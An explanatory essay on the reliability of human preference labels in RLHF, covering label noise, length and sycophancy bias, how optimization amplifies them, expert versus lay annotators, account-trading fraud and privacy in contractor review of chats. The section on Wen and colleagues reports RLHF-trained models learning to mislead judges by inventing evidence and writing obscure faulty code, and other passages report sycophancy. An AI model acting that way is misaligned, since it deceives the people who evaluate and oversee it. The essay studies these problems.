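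The pool that judges by length has the higher agreement rate because its labelers share a rule, as may have happened with OpenAI's Reddit summaries in 2019. A team that chose the pool with the higher agreement rate would therefore pick the one whose errors don't average out. Discarding contested labels may not help much either. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained simulated figures to stand, walk and run from a crowd's judgements, and using only the examples with high agreement made no meaningful difference.

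Overall accuracy occasionally reveals a systematic error, because random mistakes can lower it to 50% but no further. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels for a simulated hand manipulating a pen contradicted the task's score 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but unless the samples were small, the annotators were probably rewarding something the score left out.

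### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

Researchers can test the arithmetic by corrupting labels and training on them. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, an early systematic study, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to label pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of assistant replies. They treated these labels as correct, then made between 5% and 50% of them wrong. They trained a smaller model on the corrupted labels with DPO and measured how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's output to its output from before this training.

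When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong and did slight harm at 50%. The formula predicts roughly this pattern. A label is worth 16% of a clean one when 30% are wrong, 4% when 40% are wrong and 1% when 45% are wrong.

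Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: uniform flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random disturbances to the judge's scores. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm, which suggested to them that only the rate matters. But none favored a particular kind of answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about labelers who share a habit.

Experiments from 2026 also find that training can tolerate a good deal of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the scaling trend it studied kept its form, with a slightly looser fit, when a third of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The researchers suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models,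 from 84% to 80% when a quarter were replaced, to 76% when half were, and to 53% when all were. Arbitrary labels do less damage than reversed ones because some of them are correct by chance.

A reward model's accuracy can understate the damage from random labeling errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed random labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes on the data. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, too little for most audits to catch. But reversing 16% of labels for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers.

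Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's scores for them kept rising as the number of replies grew. A team watching only those scores would think the selection was working. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, so this test cannot detect errors that were already in HH-RLHF.

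Two of Wu's other results suggest that random error does more harm than the formula implies. As the labels got worse, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, and even pure noise didn't produce random scores. The harm also depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. People probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so experiments that flip labels uniformly may understate the harm.

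Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) ran the closest test of the length pool in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained a model on Anthropic's comparisons after reversing some labels, either at random or to favor shorter answers. Dr. DPO, which is designed to tolerate noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%. Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which held up better, but their result still suggests that a remedy for random errors can make results worse when the errors are systematic.

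Labeling errors are much less likely to average out when one answer key grades every attempt at a problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training in which a program checks a model's answers against stored solutions. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong annotations rose, with measurable losses at 20 to 30% and no safe level. Rubrics written by a single expert probably carry a similar risk.

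None of these experiments shows which pool real annotators resemble. Wu's 50 participants, recruited online, agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 68% of the time, matching the accuracy of both imaginary pools. (Wu also describes the 63% agreement rate for Anthropic's project as agreement between researchers and annotators, which supports the less flattering reading of that figure.) To find a shared habit, researchers have to look at which answers annotators preferred.

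### Confidence, agreement and length

Confident writing makes factual mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers, who couldn't see those instructions, to mark errors. The researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more.

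The crowdworkers were paying attention. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included replies that belonged to a different prompt, and annotators rated them lower more than 97% of the time. This check detects annotators who don't read the replies, but not those who read a confident falsehood and believe it. When other annotators rated overall quality by their own standards, refusing to answer lowered a reply's score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers knew what they were testing when they made their own labels, so their count is only an estimate.

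Annotators may also reward a model for agreeing with the user, which is called sycophancy when the agreement is unwarranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but its effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

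In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and paired a reply that corrected the user with a persuasive one that agreed. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The researchers suggest combining more people's judgements to improve the labels. By the same arithmetic as in the length pool, this works only on misconceptions that more than half of the judges recognize as false.

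Agreeing with the user is often correct, though, and a later study from Meta takes this into account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade about 42,000 examples from three datasets on how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

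This weakens the idea that annotators just like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that annotators who reward agreement for good reasons can still teach the model the wrong lesson. A reward model trained on many cases of deserved agreement may learn to favor agreement in general.

The preference for length can be small in the data. In the comparisons analyzed by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew like this, according to earlier research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Reward models may also rely on features such as length more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines this possibility by comparing how strongly each feature correlates with human choices and with model scores.

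Annotators also favor lists, emojis and bold type. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that discarding every comparison with a formatting bias reduces the bias but makes the reward model much less accurate. The discarded labels evidently contained useful judgements too. Developers have tried to correct for length in particular, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models penalize it.

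### Why optimization makes a small bias bigger

Training against a reward model turns small differences in score into large differences in behavior. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a shared habit leads annotators to choose the warmer one 53% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that this gives the warmer answer an advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points. Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. At the ideal end point of training,

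new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / λ)

If the model initially gave each answer half the time and λ is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), the odds of the warmer answer rise by a factor of 3.3, so the model gives it 77% of the time. With λ at 0.05, it does so 92% of the time, even though the annotators were nearly indifferent.

Random labeling errors shrink all the gaps between scores by roughly the same proportion. This weakens training, but a team can compensate by lowering the penalty. If labelers share a habit of favoring warmth or length, lowering the penalty doesn't remove it, because the change strengthens the reward for those traits along with the reward for accuracy.

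Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this amplification occurs. Under light optimization, a model agrees with false claims more often if its agreeing answers score higher, on average, than its correcting ones. Under heavy optimization, the highest scores matter most, so a reward model that prefers corrections on average can still produce sycophancy if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, there is almost nothing to amplify. In their experiments, gaps in reward between agreeing and correcting answers were common and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration tested.

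Evidence from commercial models is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, an Anthropic model. But when they used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two forms decreased. They also had the reward model choose from 4,096 replies about the hardest misconceptions, written by a model instructed to be sycophantic. Its pick was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truthfulness.

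Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that when developers correct a bias by removing the reward for length, optimization can shift to another feature that is more common in preferred answers.

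### Human habits and working conditions

People who have never worked for a labeling vendor show the same habits. The French government runs compar:IA, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. The project's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that visitors may favor answers that are longer, sound more confident, or use more emojis. It attributes many such effects to human judgement rather than to annotation errors.

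Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a rough comparison between the public and hired annotators. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users of a public website vote on answers, voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The margin was 3.4 points among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. The prompts, models and instructions all differed, so the figures don't show that paying people removes the bias. But vendors can hardly be its main cause, since it was strongest among the public.

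Vendors can plausibly make shared errors worse by having many annotators work under the same conditions. A gap in the guidelines affects every annotator, as when the instructions for OpenAI's 2019 summaries didn't mention copying. Annotators who lack expertise tend to fall back on the same visible cues, and those in a hurry have no time to check those cues. Sharma and colleagues kept their crowdworkers from looking anything up, and a tight time limit would probably have much the same effect.

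Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain of the work could also skew labels. Annotators who spend long shifts reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If this adds 15 percentage points to the comforting answer's chance of winning in a fifth of the labels, the overall increase is 0.2 × 15, or 3 points, enough to produce the 53% in the example above.

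Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If annotators work in groups of n, and the correlation between judgements within a group is ρ, then N annotators provide as much information as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent annotators. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the size of the 3-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

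These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a shift in RLHF labels, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, which share vendors and some working conditions with preference ranking. If their hypothesis is right, an annotator's choices should drift over a session, and colleagues' choices should shift together when a vendor changes its policies. Testing this would require records of who made each label, when, and what they had read beforehand, which public datasets rarely include.

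## What can annotators without the relevant expertise not see?

Annotators who don't know enough to judge an answer tend to make the same mistakes, because they all judge it by its length, fluency and confidence instead. But much labeling work needs no special knowledge, and non-experts can do it cheaply and well.

### Four amateurs for one expert

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow and colleagues, 2008) made the classic case for non-experts. The researchers gave five language tasks to Mechanical Turk workers, with ten workers labeling each item, and compared the results with experts' labels. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, fear, joy and three other emotions. Ratings were scored on how closely they tracked the experts' average, with 1 being a perfect match. A single expert scored 0.58 on average and a single worker 0.42. But the averaged ratings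 of four workers did slightly better than one expert, and those of ten workers scored 0.67.

It took two workers to match an expert on anger and nine on surprise, while ten fell just short on fear. The whole task, with 7,000 ratings, cost $2.

In another task, workers chose which of three meanings "president" had in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the expert answer key only once, and in that case the key was wrong because an expert had marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

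Averaging works here because nearly everyone who reads English can do the job, so most of the errors are slips or personal quirks. It can't supply knowledge that most of the pool lacks. Take the question of whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, and suppose that annotators who know the drugs pick the right answer 90% of the time. The rest pick it only 35% of the time, because the wrong answer reads better. If s is the share who know the drugs, a large majority vote will be right only when

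0.9s + 0.35(1 − s) > 0.5

which requires s to be above about 27%. Above that share, extra votes make the label more reliable. Below it, they make the wrong label more certain.

### Translations that read well

The cleanest comparison of professionals with a crowd comes from machine translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had both groups score the same translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The texts came from a 2020 translation competition and included versions by human translators. These are some of the scores for 2,000 segments of news translated from Chinese into English, with each version's rank out of ten:

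| Version | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translation B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| DeepMind (machine) | 5.07 (3rd) | 3.97 (8th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation, while the crowd's favorite was a machine translation that the professionals ranked seventh. The crowd's scores are noisier because only one crowd worker rated each segment, compared with three professionals. But each crowd score averages about 2,000 ratings, which should have been enough to reveal the quarter-point lead that the professionals gave human translators over the best machine.

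The crowd did much better on translations from English into German. The correlation between the two groups' rankings, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.94 for German and 0.34 for Chinese. The professionals' scores also differed much more for German, with 1.84 points between the best and worst versions compared with 0.45 for Chinese. Non-experts can apparently rank outputs correctly when the differences are large, but not when they are small.

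Even in German, the crowd and the professionals disagreed about a translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. The professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

A second group of professionals marked every error in the same texts and classified it by type and severity. This widened the human translators' lead over the machines, and most of the penalty points came from errors of accuracy rather than fluency. A mistranslation can be good English, so a reader needs strong Chinese to catch it. In the competition's official evaluation, crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and they ranked human translation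 B last of nine.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the research supporting the use of crowds to judge translation tested weaker systems, so its conclusions may not hold for better ones. The same caution applies to Snow and colleagues' results if developers use them to justify cheap labels today.

### Stories, and the help that a comparison gives

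Some of what looks like missing expertise is the result of a badly designed task. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rate short stories from 1 to 5. People on Reddit had written 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had written another 200 from the same prompts. The table shows how many points higher each group rated the human stories.

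| Quality | Workers, one kind of story at a time | Workers, both stories side by side | Teachers, one kind of story at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

The first column gives a range because three groups of workers rated the human stories on different days. Workers who saw only one kind of story rated human writing and GPT-2's almost the same, even though GPT-2's often wandered off the prompt. When workers saw both kinds together, they reported about two thirds of the difference the teachers saw. Neither the workers nor the teachers found a meaningful difference in grammar, because GPT-2's grammar was generally sound.

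This is encouraging for preference labels, which come from side-by-side comparisons. It also shows that the teachers' advantage came partly from practice. The teachers rated 200 stories of each kind and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two.

Care also mattered. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. The experiment can't separate the effect of the teachers' knowledge from that of how carefully they read. The teachers cost about 30% more than the workers ($187.50 versus $144 for 200 stories).

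Lay readers can fail to recognize better writing even when they compare passages side by side. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same assignment. The 28 writers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, as did 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. No writer judged their own work.

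The trained writers picked the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57% of the time. (These percentages are converted from the study's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, which gives the square of the ordinary odds, so the conversion starts by taking the square root.) A reward model trained on the writers' labels would discourage this prose, while one trained on the general readers' labels would encourage it.

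The trained writers agreed with one another moderately well, with a kappa of 0.41. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, barely above chance, so their preference for the AI's writing emerged only over thousands of judgements. Unlike the general readers, the writers also marked down excerpts that detection software scored as likely to be AI-written, partly because those excerpts were full of clichés.

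Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. This removed most of the telltale style, and the writers now preferred the AI's excerpts for quality 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. The writers had evidently been objecting to a specific fault that training could fix, but the general readers' labels would have given a developer little reason to fix it.

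But prose has no answer key. The writers were judging work by people with the same training, and may share tastes that most readers don't. If a developer wants to please general readers, it should buy general readers' labels. In Coyne's terms, each group gives evidence about its own community's views, and the developer has to decide which community's views it wants.

### When the model learns what judges don't check

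All these judges rated texts that didn't change in response to their ratings. In RLHF, training keeps changing the model to get higher ratings, so a fault that judges overlook can become more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two kinds of problem. In one, a model read a passage of several thousand words, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both kinds have correct answers, so the researchers could check the human judges' ratings.

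For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with reward models built from human judgements, and one version used votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to do the same for the programming task. People in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They then recruited 35 people through Upwork to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

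After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, although hardly more of them were correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. With the first reward model on the reading task, judges reached the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time, which is too often for random mistakes to explain.

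The judges earned more for correct verdicts, used the full three minutes to read answers, and spent slightly longer on programs after the model was trained than before, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model had become better at inventing supporting evidence and keeping bad arguments consistent. Its faulty programs were more tangled and hard to follow, and they often passed every test a judge thought to write. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the answer was correct, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

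These judges were competent readers and programmers who had too little time to check everything. The experiment shows what happens when judges can't verify an answer, and lack of knowledge is another common reason they can't. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' skill, so we don't know how well an expert would have resisted being misled. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find more ways to look right.

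### Medicine, law and code

Medicine has some of the strongest reasons to pay for experts, but few studies compare them with laypeople. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions phrased the way patients ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, and scored ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all the models favorably and about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete.

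Fifteen raters is a small sample, and the two groups partly answered different questions, since the lay ratings covered qualities such as trust and ease of understanding. But ordinary preference labeling is similar, because a layperson asked which medical answer is better can judge which is clearer but can only guess which is more accurate.

Omissions are probably the hardest faults for a layperson to notice, because nothing in the response points to them. OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey that covers HealthBench, reports that models are still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking the context they need. An annotator who doesn't know what a doctor would have asked is unlikely to penalize a model for not asking it.

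Physicians still respond to presentation. On *MedArena* (2026), a platform where clinicians compare models' answers, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804. Bold text and lists also predicted which answer won. Length no longer predicted the winner once the analysis accounted for other features, and the ranking of the models barely changed, so clinicians probably didn't often choose style over substance.

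In *CQA-Eval* (2025), annotators who rated whole clinical answers scored those written by physicians below the models' answers for correctness. The difference disappeared when annotators rated one sentence at a time. The physicians' answers were shorter, and the researchers suspect that annotators mistook length for information. Hiring medical experts may therefore not be enough if they give each answer only one overall rating.

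There seems to be no published study comparing lawyers' and laypeople's labels on the same legal answers, although advertised rates for lawyers are among the highest. For code, Wen and colleagues show that people who can program still miss errors under time pressure. Expertise may still make a difference in both fields, but AI developers are paying for much of it because it seems likely to help, without good evidence that it does.

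### Who is actually behind the credential?

Vendors have responded to this problem by recruiting people with credentials. A résumé is easy to check at scale and shows what someone has studied, but it doesn't show whether she will spot a wrong dose in a fluent answer. Mercor also has applicants do an AI interview, but the company says that only a small percentage of them must share their screen to show their work, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. An interview can test whether an applicant can talk about pharmacology, but to test whether she can judge answers about it, a vendor would have to give her answers with errors it already knows about.

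Real experts can also end up doing work that doesn't use their expertise. The same report describes a trained video editor who applied to Mercor for a video-editing role. Six months later she was writing captions for clips and rating AI-generated videos. Her training may have helped with the ratings, but writing captions hardly requires it. Others did work closer to their backgrounds, such as a former automotive journalist who critiqued AI-written news articles.

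*The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a polemical blog post, makes the stronger accusation that Scale AI hired supposed experts in bulk without proper vetting, deliberately mismatched workers and tasks to justify low pay, and left highly qualified recruits idle while cheaper workers kept working. The post draws mostly on leaks and other people's investigations, so it is better evidence that the complaint exists than of how common these practices are.

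Sometimes the person who passed the check isn't the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade verified accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays more in richer countries, so an account registered in Spain or Canada is valuable to someone in Kenya. The buyer connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in the country where the account is registered. Some owners instead keep the account and split the pay with the person who does the work. One Kenyan worker, who said he covered mathematics, chemistry and biology, told the reporters that a Canadian owner gave him half.

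Most of the numbers come from the people selling accounts. One claimed to set up ten false accounts a day, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his. When the reporters tried to buy an account, the seller took $100, asked for another $50 and never delivered, so some of this market is fraud. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must verify their identity before working, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary.

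A Kenyan mathematician working through a Canadian's account may give excellent labels, perhaps better than the account's owner would. But the developer has no reason to rely on the vendor's screening, because the vendor never interviewed the person doing the labeling.

The harm impostors do depends on how the developer collects labels. In the ibuprofen example, a majority vote of many annotators was right as long as more than 27% of them knew the drugs, so a pool with many impostors could still produce good labels. But if a developer collects one label per item, as teams often do, each impostor's mistakes enter the data uncorrected. With 70% real experts, the same assumptions give about 74% correct labels (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.35). Rubrics are even more vulnerable, because one impostor's checklist may be used to grade thousands of answers.

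### When the experts are wrong

Paying for experts doesn't guarantee one reliable answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging answers to clinical questions sometimes disagreed, though combining several physicians' verdicts settled most cases. The strongest language models agreed with the physicians nearly as well as an individual physician did. A developer that buys only one doctor's label per item therefore gets one informed opinion and will not learn which items other doctors would dispute.

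Some disagreement between experts comes from lapses and gaps in general knowledge. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, two English teachers met to re-rate the stories on which they had differed most. In about a fifth of cases, a teacher contradicted her earlier rating because of a lapse the first time. Other differences arose because one teacher lacked general knowledge that a story relied on. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was.

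Experts also write answer keys with errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked 321 of the test's chemistry and biology questions using one of these agents and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, later did its own checks and put the error rate at 18%.

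Hurried review partly explains the wrong answers in "Humanity's Last Exam". According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify its answer fully. The test's design made the errors more likely, because its makers wanted questions that the best AI models would get wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key easily meets that requirement.

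Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Discarding every question where a model's answer matches the key leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%, although no expert was unusually careless.

HealthBench, the German clinical questions and Humanity's Last Exam are test sets, not training feedback, so their error rates may not match those in the data that developers buy. But vendors now sell problems chosen because current models fail them, and they will collect faulty answer keys in the same way unless someone checks them.

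### Which labels expertise changes

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes evidence that crowd workers judge a text's form more than its content. It also cites work on summaries that recommends using experts to judge usefulness and repetition, but finds crowd workers suitable for other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully. The later comparisons fit this division fairly well.

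Expertise changes the label when an answer's fault isn't visible in the answer itself. A lay annotator can't see that a dose is too high, that a smooth English sentence mistranslates the Chinese, or that a doctor would have asked about kidney disease first. Adding more lay votes doesn't help, and training a model on human feedback can make these faults harder to see. Expertise changes the label much less when everyone can see what matters, as with the mood of a headline, grammar, or a story that ignores its prompt. Laypeople are better judges of whether an explanation is clear to a layperson. Expertise can reverse the label on literary quality, but whether that improves the label depends on whom the developer wants to please.

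As models improve, a task that non-experts could once judge can come to require expertise. In 2021, crowd workers comparing two stories side by side could notice most of what was wrong with GPT-2's. By 2025, general readers comparing excerpts in the same way preferred the AI's writing to that of trained writers, though trained writers could still see the flaws in the AI's writing.

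## What do annotators not know about the task they are judging?

An annotator who works through a vendor often sees only a prompt, some responses and a set of guidelines. She may not know who the user is, what the model can do, why a guideline exists, or what effect her earlier labels had. The commissioning team usually knows these things or can find out. Any of them can change which response is better, so even a pharmacist who knows every drug interaction can pick the wrong answer if she doesn't know who asked the question or whether the model could look anything up.

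### Who is asking, and why

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "Yesterday I go to the market and buy fish. So fresh!" Response A is "That sounds delicious! What did you cook?" Response B asks the same question but first corrects the verbs to "went" and "bought". Most annotators who saw only this exchange would probably choose A, because few people like having their grammar corrected in the middle of a story. But if the user had told the chatbot last week that she was learning English and wanted it to correct every mistake, B would be the better response.

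The example is invented, but annotators do handle conversations like it. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in the data trade for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a Mercor contractor he calls Katya, rated a chatbot's conversations with real users on qualities such as tone. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the feature, many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing their English. Annotators can infer a purpose like that from a long conversation, but often not from a single message.

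Choosing A for a learner is a systematic error that careful, expert annotators still make, so buying more labels doesn't help. Even if the chatbot has a record of each user's earlier requests and could use it to treat learners differently, these labels would train it to leave everyone's grammar alone.

### Letting annotators read real conversations

OpenAI gives some annotators more of this background by showing them what real users wrote. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' prompts, and sometimes whole conversations. A contractor picks a task, reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several responses. Some prompts appear below a "user memories summary", an overview of what that person has used ChatGPT for before, which can include where they may live. A note that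 the user was learning English would be enough to reverse the label on the message about the fish.

Real conversations also show the team more accurately what people ask. On Katya's first Mercor project, hundreds of people invented questions that users might ask a chatbot. People who write questions for a living probably make them clearer and more complete than real users do. OpenAI's annotators were already judging responses to real requests for InstructGPT in 2022, but the memories summary describes the person as well as the request.

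If annotators summarize the user's intent in writing before rating, a team could also tell why their ratings differ. Two annotators who rate a response differently may disagree about its quality or about what the user wanted, and an ordinary preference label doesn't show which. But the annotators are still guessing at the intent and can't check with the user, and a wrong guess affects every rating they give on that task.

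Annotators who know more about the user may still lack clear guidelines. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports one contractor's complaint that the guidelines often changed and sometimes contradicted one another. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that the contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, and infers that other teams probably do. If so, Lily's ratings cover only part of what makes a response good, and their effect depends on how OpenAI combines them with the accuracy checks. Cox describes the process but not its results, so it is unclear whether the extra background has improved the labels.

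### What the background costs in privacy

People use ChatGPT as a therapist, an assistant or a friend, and in some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked it to keep the conversation private. The contractors don't see usernames. Before a conversation reaches them, OpenAI runs it through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss personal information, including unusual identifiers, and can also remove too much.

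The details that identify someone are often the ones that determine the best answer, so a privacy filter can do harm by removing too much or too little. Suppose a user asks how to complain about her manager and mentions that she is one of three nurses at a village clinic. Advice to complain anonymously would be useless to her, since the manager would know who had written. If the filter removes the detail, an annotator may reward that advice. If the filter leaves it in, the annotator can narrow the user down to three people. Removing names and phone numbers affects the labels very little, but a team can't remove everything identifying and still give annotators the full context.

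Companies also differ in how they get permission. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI makes conversations available for training by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, but not on its business and education plans. Switching this off excludes only later conversations. Anthropic reviews conversations only from users who have switched a setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

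These defaults affect the labels as well as users' privacy. People who change their settings to share their conversations may not be typical users, and a sample drawn mainly from personal accounts will underrepresent work done on business accounts. OpenAI's default gives it a larger and probably more representative sample of personal use, but that sample includes many people who don't know that contractors may read what they write.

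OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about human readers, but after publication it pointed to a help page. Tom's Hardware found that the notice on that page was at least two years old. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but probably not where most users would see it.

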